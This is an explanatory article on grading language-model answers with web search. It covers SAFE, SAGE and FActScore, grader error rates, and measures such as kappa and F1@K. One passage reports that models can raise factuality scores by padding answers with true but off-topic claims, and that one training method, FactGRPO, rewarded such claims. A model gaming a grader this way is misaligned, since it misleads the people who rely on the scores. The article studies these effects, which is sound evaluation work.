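# Checking language model answers with web search: accuracy gains and grader errors

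## How a search-based fact check works and what it measures

In a search-based fact check, a language model reads web search results and then judges whether a statement is correct. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent answers whether or not the answers are true. Checking them by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers and companies often use another model, called a grader. The grader reads a question and an answer and gives a verdict, usually "correct" or "incorrect". Unlike a search-based grader, a closed-book grader relies only on what it retained from training.

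Many published accuracy figures for language models are counts of grader verdicts, so they include the grader's mistakes. A meta-analysis in *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) found that researchers studying model uncertainty rarely validate automated graders against human judgements.

### From an answer to a verdict

*SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a paper on grading short answers from summarised search results, reproduces in full a case in which a model was asked when the last perfect game in baseball took place (a game in which no opposing batter reaches base). The model answered that Félix Hernández of the Seattle Mariners threw it on August 15, 2012. That was correct for almost eleven years but is now out of date.

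A check begins by extracting the claim, a single statement that can be understood on its own. A one-sentence answer needs little extraction, but systems such as SAFE split a long answer into many claims and check each one. A sentence like "he was 25 years old" can't be checked until it specifies who "he" was and when he was that age. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) uses this example and completes it by naming George Harrison and the release of his first solo album.

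Next, a model writes a search query. For the baseball answer it wrote "last perfect game in MLB history", leaving out Hernández. A search for "Félix Hernández perfect game 2012" would probably bring up pages confirming that he threw one in 2012, but those pages wouldn't settle whether anyone has thrown one since. The grader in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) always retrieves evidence using the question alone, so that the answer cannot affect which evidence it finds.

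A program then sends the query to a search API, which runs the search and returns the results as data. The documentation for SerpApi's *Google Organic Results API* lists the fields it extracts for each result, including the rank, title, link, date and snippet. The snippet is a short extract that the search engine chooses from the page and shows under its title.

Designs differ in what they pass to the grader. The program can paste the snippets into the grader's instructions, or open the pages and pass on their text. It can also have a model condense the results into an evidence summary, as happened with the baseball answer. According to the summary, Domingo Germán of the New York Yankees threw a perfect game on June 28, 2023. A model compared this with the answer, flagged the answer as possibly outdated, and wrote a second query, "perfect game baseball MLB after 2012". The grader then correctly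 returned "False", but it had worked from a summary of snippets rather than the text of the web pages.

The simplest search-based grader skips most of this. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), Badshah, Emami and Sajjad describe a system that first judges the answer without searching. It measures its uncertainty from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible verdicts. If the verdict is too uncertain, the system searches with the original question as the query, adds the titles, snippets and addresses of the top three results to the grader's instructions, and judges again. If the second verdict is still too uncertain, the system abstains and flags the answer for a person. In 14 to 29% of cases, the retrieved text made the grader less certain.

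Search results also change over time. The same researchers repeated their searches about three months later, with 2,000 questions from each of two collections, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. They measured overlap as the number of addresses common to the old and new top three results, divided by the number of distinct addresses in both lists. Two lists that share two of their three addresses score 0.5. The average was 0.47 for TriviaQA and 0.40 for HotpotQA. The error rate among accepted verdicts hardly changed, which suggests that the new pages were about as useful as the old ones, at least for trivia. Still, nobody can rerun such a check exactly. In *FactSearch*, Fang and Mackenzie (2026) object that commercial search APIs rank results by policies outsiders cannot inspect, which makes it hard to tell a reasoning error from a change in the search. They built a checker on a search engine that researchers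 can host themselves.

### Three roles for search

"Search improves accuracy" can mean quite different things, depending on which model does the searching.

An answering model can search before it replies. Its answers change, and if the search goes well the person asking gets a better one.

A model can also check an existing claim, such as a sentence from a speech or an encyclopedia. It labels the claim, and accuracy here means the share of claims it labels correctly. The fact-checker in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) can label a claim "supported", "refuted", "not enough information" or "conflicting evidence".

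A grader can also search to score another model's answer, which leaves the answer unchanged. A better grader gives a more accurate count of correct answers, and that count may well be lower.

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, measured both kinds of change in one experiment. They used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, whose answers they could compute from 45,441 device records. An open model, Qwen3-14B, answered every question in six set-ups. Retrieval changed its answers, raising accuracy from 4.2% closed-book to between 13.6% and 19.6% with passages from research papers, depending on the retrieval method, and to 52.6% when the model could also query the database.

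The researchers then had three graders mark the resulting 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were right. Each grader marked the answers three times: once with the computed reference answer, once with the retrieved passages and database logs, and once with none of this material. The table gives the accuracy each grader reported.

| Grader | With reference answer | With retrieved material | Closed-book |
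|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.1% | 20.8% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 25.2% | 36.0% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.5% | 31.7% | 62.1% |

The answers are the same in all of these columns. Qwen3-8B's figure fell from 62.1% to 31.7% because retrieval brought the estimate closer to the truth, but a reader might think retrieval had made the answers worse. The retrieved material came from a fixed collection of papers and a database rather than the open web, but the same misreading is possible in any study that adds search to a grader.

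A grader can estimate overall accuracy well while misjudging many individual answers. Claude Opus 5.5 with retrieved material marked 20.8% of answers correct, almost exactly the true share. But it rejected 33.2% of the correct answers (roughly 307) and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones (roughly 321), and the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out.

A grader's verdicts can affect later answers if a developer discards what the grader rejects or trains a model on its scores. Any improvement then comes from the discarding or the training, and requires a separate measurement.

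### Correct, supported, and matching the reference

A search-based grader can establish at most whether the text it retrieved supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Rashkin and colleagues define this relation precisely. A statement *s* is attributable to a source text *P* if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". They deliberately leave the accuracy of *P* out of this test and use separate measures for source quality.

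This test rates the baseball answer as supported when it is checked against a newspaper page from 2015, even though the answer is wrong. A true claim can also remain unsupported because the search finds nothing useful, so "not enough information" must not count as "false".

A system can also find the right text and still give the wrong verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. Their system retrieved the sentence that refutes it, and the model correctly concluded "refuted" in its written reasoning but then entered the verdict "supported". An automatic rule changed this verdict to "not enough information" because no passage backed it, so the final label was wrong even though the evidence was complete.

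The older way of grading doesn't use search. People set a reference answer in advance, and the grader receives the question, the reference answer and the answer under test. It only has to decide whether two short texts agree, which is far easier than working out what a handful of search results establish. In the solar-cell experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the computed truth on 99.4% of answers when it had the reference, and on 86.1% when it had retrieved material instead. Those questions are unusually hard to grade from retrieved text, because many ask for a median or a trend across hundreds of papers and the grader saw at most eight passages.

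Reference answers can go out of date, and they omit some acceptable answers. Feng and colleagues had people research the facts behind 400 answers from an existing collection, which had been labelled by whether they matched a reference list. They estimate that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect were right, while only about 4% of those labelled correct were wrong. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong. Their grader accepts any answer that matches the reference and checks the rest against retrieved facts. On a scale from 0 to 1, its scores for correct answers averaged 0.082 below full marks, compared with 0.161 to 0.198 below for graders that used only the reference. But it was somewhat lenient, giving wrong answers an average score of 0.073, compared with 0.027 from the strictest of the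 reference-based model graders.

A grader may also fail to follow the reference answer it is given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with wrong ones and told graders to mark answers against them. On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, because it often rejected answers that matched the reference but contradicted what it had learned in training. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Stronger models may be less prone to this error, but some larger models in the study did worse than smaller ones from the same family.

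### Why graders fail without search

A closed-book grader relies only on its training data, which doesn't cover later events. If that data includes Hernández's game but not Germán's, the grader will mark the outdated answer correct. A grader and an answering model trained on similar text are also likely to be out of date about the same things, so their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

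The other common failure is accepting wrong answers that sound plausible. When asked who sings the theme song of the television show *Half & Half*, one model in the *SAGE* experiments named Erica Campbell, and the closed-book graders accepted this answer, although the singer was Melonie Daniels. GPT-3.5 also accepted 81% of its own answers to questions from AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous questions, while a grader with reference answers accepted 67%. On NQ-Open, which consists of questions people typed into Google, the figures were 91% and 56%. Lack of knowledge does not fully explain this, because Badshah and colleagues observe that a model can answer a question correctly and still accept a contradictory answer when grading.

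A grader that accepts too many wrong answers can reverse a comparison between systems. In the solar-cell study, the closed-book answering system was the least accurate of the six, with 4.2% of its answers correct, but both Qwen graders ranked it first when they worked closed-book. Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of that system's wrong answers.

GPT-3.5 is an old model and the Qwen graders are small, so these numbers should not be generalized to all graders. Claude Opus 5.5, grading the same solar-cell answers closed-book, accepted only 11.1% of the wrong ones but rejected 30.7% of the right ones because it could not confirm them. It too accepted many of the wrong answers from the system that queried a database (46.6%), perhaps because a precise figure from a database looks trustworthy.

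Badshah and colleagues point out in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* that when a grader fails in these ways, it gives no sign that the verdict is unreliable.

### How to read the numbers

The plainest way to state an improvement is the absolute gain, the accuracy after a change minus the accuracy before it, in percentage points. A rise from 40% to 70% is a gain of 30 points. A rise from 90% to 95% is a gain of 5 points and looks minor beside it. Yet each of these changes removes half of the errors that were there to remove. The share of errors removed captures this:

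share of errors removed = (after − before) / (1 − before)

with accuracies written as fractions, so that (0.95 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.5. The two measures together make it possible to compare a weak model, which has plenty of room to improve, with a strong one that has little.

The share of errors removed is a net figure, since retrieved material can also introduce new errors. In the solar-cell study, it raised Qwen3-8B's agreement with the truth from 49.2% to 70.5%, which cut its errors by about 42%. The share of wrong answers the model accepted fell from 58.0% to 25.6%, but the share of right answers it rejected almost doubled, from 22.4% to 44.5%.

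For graders, raw agreement with people or with a known truth can flatter badly. Take 100 answers of which 80 are right. A grader accepts all 80, and also accepts 15 of the 20 wrong ones. It agrees with the truth on 85 answers out of 100, which sounds respectable for a grader that missed three quarters of the errors. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much agreement would arise by chance:

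kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The grader accepts 95% of answers, and 80% are right. If it gave verdicts at random in those proportions, it would accept a right answer in 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of cases and reject a wrong one in 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%, so chance agreement is 77%. Actual agreement is 85%, which makes kappa (0.85 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77), or about 0.35. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. A grader that accepted all 100 answers would agree with the truth 80% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

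For Claude Opus 5.5's closed-book solar-cell answers, Han and colleagues report 84.9% raw agreement, practically the same as in the invented example, and a kappa of 0.56. Most of those answers were wrong and the grader identified most of the wrong ones, so chance accounts for less of the agreement than in the invented example. Papers often call a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect", but these labels are a convention. Kappa also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, so the same grader can get different values on different sets of questions.

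Macro F1 is another measure that keeps the larger class from dominating the score. For each class, here "right" and "wrong" answers, precision is the share of the grader's verdicts for that class that are correct, and recall is the share of answers in that class that the grader identifies. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro F1 is the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores. The grader in the example has an F1 of 0.91 on right answers and 0.40 on wrong ones, where it found only 5 of 20. Its macro F1 is 0.66, because the 20 wrong answers as a group count as much as the 80 right ones.

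## SAFE: checking long answers claim by claim with Google Search

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a Google DeepMind system, splits a long answer into claims and checks each one with Google Search. A short answer such as a name or date needs only one verdict, but a biography of several paragraphs usually mixes true and false statements, so SAFE and similar systems count how many claims the evidence supports.

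### From Wikipedia to Google Search

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), SAFE's forerunner, checked claims against Wikipedia. The researchers asked three systems to write biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. A model split each biography into claims, and freelancers corrected the list. Other freelancers then looked up each claim in the English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. A biography's FActScore is the share of its claims that are supported. The average was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web.

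A claim labelled "not supported" can still be true. One biography placed Zamfir Arbore on the staff of the newspaper *Românul*. An annotator marked this unsupported, apparently because Arbore's page doesn't mention it, although the newspaper's page does.

Human labelling cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether each claim is true. They report an error rate below 2%, but this is the difference between the automatic and human average scores for a whole system, not the share of wrong verdicts. Achieving that rate also requires choosing the right variant for each system. One variant came within 1.4 points of the human score for InstructGPT and within 0.4 for ChatGPT, but was 9.9 points too low for PerplexityAI.

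*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAFE, which checks claims with Google Search instead of Wikipedia. The paper also introduced LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics that GPT-4 wrote to elicit long answers. OpenAI has since used prompts from both LongFact and FActScore to test its models.

### How SAFE reaches a verdict

A model first splits the answer into claims, using the FActScore instructions almost unchanged. It then adds missing names to claims such as "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which doesn't identify the film.

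SAFE then checks whether each claim is relevant to the question. If someone asks about the Eiffel Tower and the answer mentions that the Nile is in Egypt, SAFE should leave that claim out of the score, even though it is true.

SAFE then runs, by default, five Google searches for each remaining claim, and a grader decides whether the results support it. The grader receives the snippets themselves, not a summary as in the baseball example.

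At five searches per claim, an answer with 25 claims can require 125 searches. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, ran SAFE one step at a time and found that it took an average of 28.7 minutes and $0.49 per answer.

### The F1@K score

The share of supported claims, called precision, favours short answers. A model that writes one safe sentence about a person gets a perfect score. SAFE's score, F1@K, therefore also asks whether the answer contains enough supported claims. If an answer has T claims, of which S are supported, and K is the number of supported claims that counts as enough, then

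precision P = S / T

recall R = S / K, or 1 if S is greater than K

F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

and the score is 0 if no claim is supported.

*FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty with 14 claims, of which Wikipedia supports 6. Precision is 6/14, or 0.43. With K = 7, recall is 6/7, or 0.86, and F1@K is 0.57.

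The score depends heavily on K. According to DailyAI, the SAFE researchers used K = 64, the median number of claims in an answer, and K = 178, the maximum. With K = 64, the Flaherty biography has a recall of 0.09 and its score falls to 0.15. A longer biography with 60 claims, 24 of them supported, would score 0.39 despite its slightly lower precision of 0.40. Longer answers tend to be less precise. Zhao and colleagues found that precision in GPT-4o's biographies fell from 94.5% to 90.5% as the requested length rose from 100 to 500 words. When K is large, the gain in recall from a longer answer can easily outweigh a drop of that size.

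K can also depend on which models are compared. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) sets it to the median number of claims across all the models' answers. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) changed the set of models, the scores of identical answers moved by more than 0.1.

### Was SAFE better than people?

Wei and colleagues tested SAFE on the biographies that the FActScore freelancers had labelled, which contain about 16,000 claims. SAFE agreed with the freelancers on 72% of them. The researchers examined a sample of 100 disagreements and found SAFE right in 76. They described its performance as "superhuman". Human labelling cost $4 per biography, and SAFE cost about one-twentieth of that, or roughly 20 cents.

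The check covered only disagreements, and two raters who agree can both be wrong. Suppose that a share *a* of the verdicts on which SAFE and the freelancers agreed was correct. Then, over all claims,

SAFE's accuracy = 0.72 × a + 0.28 × 0.76

freelancers' accuracy = 0.72 × a + 0.28 × 0.24, at most

(The second figure is a maximum because there were three possible labels, so both sides could be wrong when they disagreed.) The unknown term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. SAFE is about 15 points ahead whatever *a* is, and the sample of 100 is large enough that chance is unlikely to reverse the order. The missing check therefore doesn't undermine the ranking, but it leaves SAFE's actual accuracy unknown. If every shared verdict was correct, SAFE was right on 93% of claims and the freelancers on at most 79%. If a fifth of the shared verdicts were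 wrong, those figures drop to 79% and at most 64%.

A more serious problem is that the freelancers and SAFE had different tasks. The freelancers judged whether Wikipedia supported a claim, while SAFE could search the whole web. A freelancer who marked a true claim "not supported" because it was missing from Wikipedia had followed the instructions. When Min and colleagues gave the same claims to two freelancers, the two agreed on 88 to 96% of them, depending on which system wrote the biography. Careless work would not normally produce such high agreement, so much of the 28% disagreement with SAFE may come from the different evidence and instructions.

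The word "superhuman" also drew an objection from the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who suggested in VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* that it might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. The freelancers earned $15 to $25 an hour, so "underpaid" is debatable, but they were not professional fact-checkers, and the study did not compare SAFE with any.

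Zhao and colleagues later compared SAFE with human labels on every claim in a sample, not just on disagreements as in the original test. Three annotators with access to the whole internet labelled 786 claims from the same biography task, and SAFE matched the majority label on 84.5% of them. If SAFE was equally accurate on the original 16,000 claims, about 12% of the verdicts it shared with the freelancers were wrong. This estimate is rough because the claims were different, but SAFE's accuracy on the original claims was probably well below 93%, the highest figure consistent with the original test.

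### Where the errors come from

Some errors arise before any search, when SAFE extracts claims from the answer. In *VeriFact* (2025), four annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted and found 12.7% of them incomplete. About half of the incomplete claims had lost a condition, and 38% did not make clear whom or what they were about. When a claim loses a condition, the grader can give a correct verdict on something the answer never stated. SAFE also missed an average of 1.24 claims per answer.

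SAFE can also split statements too finely. It split one statement about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. The statement then counts four times in the score. Song and colleagues asked three annotators to compare SAFE's lists of claims with those of their own system, VeriScore, which skips opinions, advice and other unverifiable content. The annotators preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgements. However, the researchers left out SAFE's relevance test to save time and money, which might have removed some of the more trivial claims, such as "3.2 is a number".

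Even so, splitting an answer into pieces seems to help a grader measure how wrong it is. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) took correct answers to 100 questions and produced five versions of each, from a faithful paraphrase to one full of errors. They measured the correlation between scores and the level of error, where −1 would be perfect. When Llama 3.3 70B graded whole answers, the correlation was −0.74. When the same model only split the answers and a small specialised model compared the pieces with the reference answer, it was −0.83. All of these graders had reference answers, so the experiment does not test graders that depend on retrieved evidence.

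The relevance test is harder to judge. Song and colleagues ran SAFE's extraction on five texts and found that the test removed 11% of 211 claims, and that 58% of the removed claims were relevant. In one answer to a request for examples of especially beautiful castles, SAFE discarded the construction dates of one of the castles. Zhao and colleagues dropped the test because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in the answers they studied.

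But without such a test, a model can improve its score by adding true statements that nobody asked for. Amatya and colleagues studied five methods of training models to be more factual and found supported but off-topic claims in about two fifths of the long answers. One of the methods, FactGRPO, rewarded such claims almost as if they were relevant. Filtering out off-topic claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on more general requests. Like SAFE's filter, however, this one often removed relevant claims. Where two human annotators agreed on a claim's relevance, the filter had correctly judged 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

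Zhao and colleagues attribute many of SAFE's wrong verdicts to search snippets, which often lack context and can mislead the grader. They also found that SAFE's five queries returned many duplicates, and that the extra results could distract it. Their system, BAFE, compares each claim with a Wikipedia page and runs a single Google search only if the page does not support the claim. BAFE agreed with the annotators on 89.3% of claims, about 5 points more than SAFE, in a quarter of the time and at about a seventh of the cost. BAFE also changes the number of searches and drops the relevance test, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of replacing snippets with full pages. BAFE has a further advantage on these biographies because every person in them has a Wikipedia page.

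In *VERISCORE*, annotators read up to ten search results for each of 320 claims from several kinds of long answer and could not reach a conclusion on 42% of the claims. Song and colleagues then opened the full web pages for 15 of the inconclusive claims and could verify only one, about Google's Angular software. Two were too vague to check, and further searching on the other twelve produced just one weak contradiction. Reading the full pages helped little because, for most of these 15 claims, the search had not found a page that settled them.

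### The same answers, very different scores

*FactReasoner* directly tests how much a score depends on the method and evidence used. Marinescu and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer 200 questions from the Reddit forum AskHistorians, and split each answer into claims once. They retrieved and stored evidence for each claim from Wikipedia and, separately, from Google, so every method judged the same claims on the same evidence. The evidence included up to 4,000 characters of text from each page, so the methods were not limited to snippets.

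The methods included VeriScore, which is closely related to SAFE, but not SAFE itself. They also included FActScore and FactVerify, a similar system with stricter instructions. The researchers' own method, FactReasoner, estimates how likely each passage is to support or contradict a claim and combines these estimates into one probability, rather than asking a model for a final verdict. In their example, one passage supports a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9, so the claim has a 0.32 probability of being true. Adding a third passage that contradicts the second raises this to 0.59. A simple version uses only the passages retrieved for the claim being checked, and a fuller version uses those retrieved for all claims in the answer.

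The table shows the share of claims that each method marked as supported, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. The claims come from 157 of the biographies that ChatGPT wrote for the FActScore study. Based on the human labels, these 157 have a precision of 62%.

| Method | AskHistorians, Wikipedia | AskHistorians, Google | Biographies, Wikipedia | Biographies, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 69% | 82% | 59% | 73% |
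| FactVerify | 37% | 71% | 47% | 72% |
| VeriScore | 25% | 66% | 38% | 72% |
| FactReasoner, simple | 21% | 53% | 42% | 66% |
| FactReasoner, fuller | 45% | 76% | 60% | 77% |

(The paper labels the FactVerify and VeriScore rows inconsistently for AskHistorians with Wikipedia evidence, so 37% and 25% may be the other way round.)

The same AskHistorians answers can be rated 21% or 82% supported, depending on the method and the evidence. The methods differ by 48 points with Wikipedia evidence alone and by 29 points with Google, presumably because Wikipedia has too little information about many of these claims and the methods treat missing evidence differently. These answers have no human labels, so the table can't show which figure is closest to the truth.

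The biographies do have human labels, and with Google evidence every method gives them a higher score than the human labels do. Marinescu and colleagues suspect that noisier web results made some false claims look supported. The labels could also contribute, because they rest on Wikipedia, and a method that accepts a true claim found only elsewhere on the web is counted as wrong. With Google evidence, the average error per biography fell for four of the five methods in the table, although Marinescu and colleagues write that it rose for all of them. It fell from 0.27 to 0.13 for VeriScore, for example, and rose only for the fuller version of FactReasoner, from 0.11 to 0.16.

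Amatya and colleagues found a similar effect in 2026. They scored biographies with VeriScore, using web search, and then checked the same claims against each person's Wikipedia article. Precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the models changed. The article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. By comparison, none of the five training methods they were testing improved substantially on the original model. A published gain of a few points therefore means little unless the same grader scored both models using the same evidence.

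### Later comparisons with human judgement

Amatya and colleagues also checked VeriScore's verdicts by hand. Two of them labelled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. It often labelled a claim "unsupported" because its search had missed the evidence, so the reported precision was probably too low. The closed-book graders in the solar-cell study were instead too lenient.

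VeriScore did worse on scientific text. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), it agreed with human annotators on 69% of claims, with a kappa of only 0.27. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more often (72%, kappa 0.30), which suggests the task was difficult or poorly defined. They also used VeriScore's search snippets as their main reference, so their agreement with VeriScore may be higher than it would have been with independent evidence.

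Other studies have followed SAFE's approach of re-examining disagreements. In *DeepFact* (2026), an automatic checker disagreed with the existing labels on 90 of 200 claims from ExpertQA, a collection of answers labelled by experts. Experts then re-labelled 30 of the disputed claims without knowing which label came from the checker, and agreed with the checker on 28. This is good evidence that many of the original labels were wrong. As with SAFE, re-examining only the disagreements cannot reveal mistakes that the checker and the original labels shared.

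A comparison with people can also depend on the quality of the grader's instructions. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), graders picked the more factual of two long answers to LongFact prompts. Graders with tools such as web search chose correctly more often than human annotators did. But GPT-4o without the tools went from 63% to 78% agreement when the researchers changed only its instructions and how they read its replies. An apparent gain from search could be much smaller when the grader without search has good instructions.

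All of these scores give every claim the same weight. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, labelled 1,913 claims from answers to Japanese questions by their importance. Only a quarter of the claims directly answered the question, and all six models were less accurate at checking those than supplementary claims. For example, an answer to the question of whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free included the false claim that there is normally a fee and the correct claim that the number to call is 119. F1@K gives these two claims equal weight.

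## SAGE: grading short answers from summarised search results

SAGE (Search-AuGmented Evaluation) grades a short answer without a reference answer. It searches the web three times, makes notes on the results and judges the answer from those notes. Unlike SAFE, which splits a long answer into many claims, SAGE treats a short answer as one claim and focuses on refining the search query. Badshah and colleagues presented it in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

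### Three rounds of search and one verdict

A single model writes the queries, summarises the results, reflects on the summaries and gives the verdict, with separate instructions for each task. If x is the question, y is the answer under test and M is the notes, which start empty, then round i runs as follows:

query qᵢ = Query(x, Mᵢ₋₁)

evidence summary Eᵢ = Summarise(Search(qᵢ))

reflection rᵢ = Reflect(x, y, Eᵢ)

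notes Mᵢ = Mᵢ₋₁ followed by (qᵢ, Eᵢ, rᵢ)

After the third round, the model reads the notes and returns "True" or "False" with a short explanation:

verdict = Judge(x, y, M₃)

Each search returns up to three results, each with a title, a snippet and an address. The reflection records whether the summary supports the answer, contradicts it or is inconclusive, and what information is still missing. The next query is for that information.

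In one published case, the question was which tennis player was born first, Javier Frana or Sherwood Stewart. The answer being graded named Stewart and gave his birth year as 1957. The first query, "Javier Frana birthday", returned Frana's birth date (December 25, 1966) but nothing about Stewart, so it was not enough to compare the two. The reflection step identified this gap, and the second query returned Stewart's actual birth date, June 6, 1946. SAGE accepted the answer because Stewart is older, and noted in its explanation that the birth year was wrong.

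SAGE never opens a web page, and the model that gives the verdict doesn't see the search snippets either. In the formal description, it reads the queries, summaries and reflections, but the published instructions have slots only for the question, the answer, the combined summaries and the combined reflections. Information on a web page therefore reaches the final grader only if the search engine includes it in a snippet and the model then keeps it in the summary. If the summary drops a date or attaches it to the wrong event, the final grader has no way to detect the error. The published instructions for summarising also call for information "relevant to the question" but have no slot for the question, so the model may have to guess it from the search results.

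If the search notes are inconclusive, SAGE's instructions allow the grader to rely on its own memory, as a closed-book grader does, and accept an answer it is confident about. If it isn't confident, it should answer "False" or state that the information is insufficient, but the output format allows only "True" or "False". A correct answer that the search failed to confirm can therefore be marked wrong.

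### The gains over closed-book grading

Badshah and colleagues drew 300 questions from each of five collections. AmbigQA, NQ-Open and TriviaQA contain mostly single-fact questions, HotpotQA requires combining facts from more than one source, and FreshQA covers recent or changing facts. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini answered all the questions, and each model then graded all three sets of answers. The paper refers to GPT-4o mini as "GPT-4o", but it is a smaller and cheaper model than GPT-4o.

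The researchers checked the graders' verdicts by having GPT-4 mark the same answers against the reference answers. The table shows how often each grader agreed with GPT-4, first closed-book and then with SAGE, averaged over the three sets of answers.

| Questions | GPT-3.5 as grader | GPT-4o mini as grader | Gemini 1.5 Pro as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 56% → 76% | 64% → 81% | 72% → 82% |
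| HotpotQA | 59% → 72% | 63% → 76% | 63% → 75% |
| AmbigQA | 68% → 78% | 72% → 83% | 77% → 80% |
| NQ-Open | 60% → 68% | 66% → 73% | 67% → 72% |
| TriviaQA | 81% → 84% | 84% → 87% | 81% → 81% |

Search helped most on questions the graders were least able to answer from memory. On GPT-3.5's answers to FreshQA, agreement rose from 51% to 79% with GPT-3.5 as grader, from 70% to 91% with GPT-4o mini, and from 83% to 89% with Gemini, removing 57%, 70% and 35% of their errors respectively. SAGE added little on TriviaQA, where all three graders were already right about four times in five. Gemini's agreement fell from 84% to 82% on GPT-3.5's answers there, a difference of about six answers in 300 that could be chance. Agreement rose in 41 of the 45 combinations of answering model, grader and collection, stayed the same in two, and fell in two, both with Gemini grading TriviaQA answers.

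Much of the improvement probably comes from accepting fewer wrong answers. On FreshQA, GPT-3.5 accepted 74% of its own answers closed-book and 43% with SAGE, while GPT-4 with the reference answers accepted 35%. On NQ-Open, GPT-3.5's acceptance rate fell from 91% to 69%, still well above GPT-4's 56%. SAGE's errors may not explain all of the remaining gap, since Feng and colleagues found that reference lists omit many acceptable answers.

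GPT-4 with a reference answer is an imperfect standard for comparison, particularly on FreshQA, where the reference may contradict what the model learned in training. Lee and colleagues tested the full-size GPT-4o on FreshQA and found that its grading accuracy fell from 97.1% to 64.3% when they replaced the references with randomly chosen wrong ones. With plausible wrong references, which are closer to what happens when a fact has changed, it fell only from 98.0% to 89.6%. They didn't test GPT-4, but its mistakes may affect some of the FreshQA figures in the table.

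Badshah and colleagues also compared the graders with people on AmbigQA and HotpotQA. Three graduate researchers marked 1,800 answers, and the majority decided each mark. The paper reports each grader's agreement with the majority mark as kappa. Averaged over the six sets of answers, kappa rose from 0.34 closed-book to 0.74 with SAGE for GPT-4o mini, and from 0.40 to 0.67 for Gemini. On AmbigQA alone, GPT-3.5's kappa rose from 0.20–0.24 to 0.57–0.64.

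The raters used the reference answers as their main benchmark, although they could look things up when unsure. That helps explain why all three agreed on 97 to 98% of answers. It also means that the comparison mainly tests whether SAGE reaches the same verdict as a person who has the reference answer. If the reference is out of date and SAGE finds the newer fact, its correct verdict can be counted as an error.

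Oddly, SAGE agreed with the raters more than GPT-4 did on GPT-4o mini's answers to AmbigQA (a kappa of 0.91 versus 0.70), even though GPT-4 had the reference answers. Ambiguous questions often have several acceptable answers, and perhaps the raters looked some of them up. On HotpotQA, GPT-4 agreed with the raters more than SAGE did, as expected (0.77 versus 0.70).

### Which steps produce the gain

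Badshah and colleagues ran simpler versions of the system to find out what each part contributes, with GPT-4o mini as both the answering model and the grader. The table shows agreement with the human raters, measured by kappa.

| Grader | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, one verdict | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Closed-book, majority of ten verdicts | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Closed-book, majority of three different models | 0.61 | 0.53 |
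| One query, raw snippets | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| SAGE with one round | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| SAGE with three rounds | 0.91 | 0.70 |

A rough conversion to raw agreement makes kappa easier to interpret. On AmbigQA, SAGE and GPT-4 with references each accepted about 63% of GPT-4o mini's answers. If the raters did the same, chance agreement is 53%, and kappas of 0.65, 0.74 and 0.91 correspond to raw agreement of about 84%, 88% and 96%. On 300 answers, the first round of summarising and reflecting would correct a net 13 or so verdicts compared with raw snippets, and the next two rounds would correct about 24 more.

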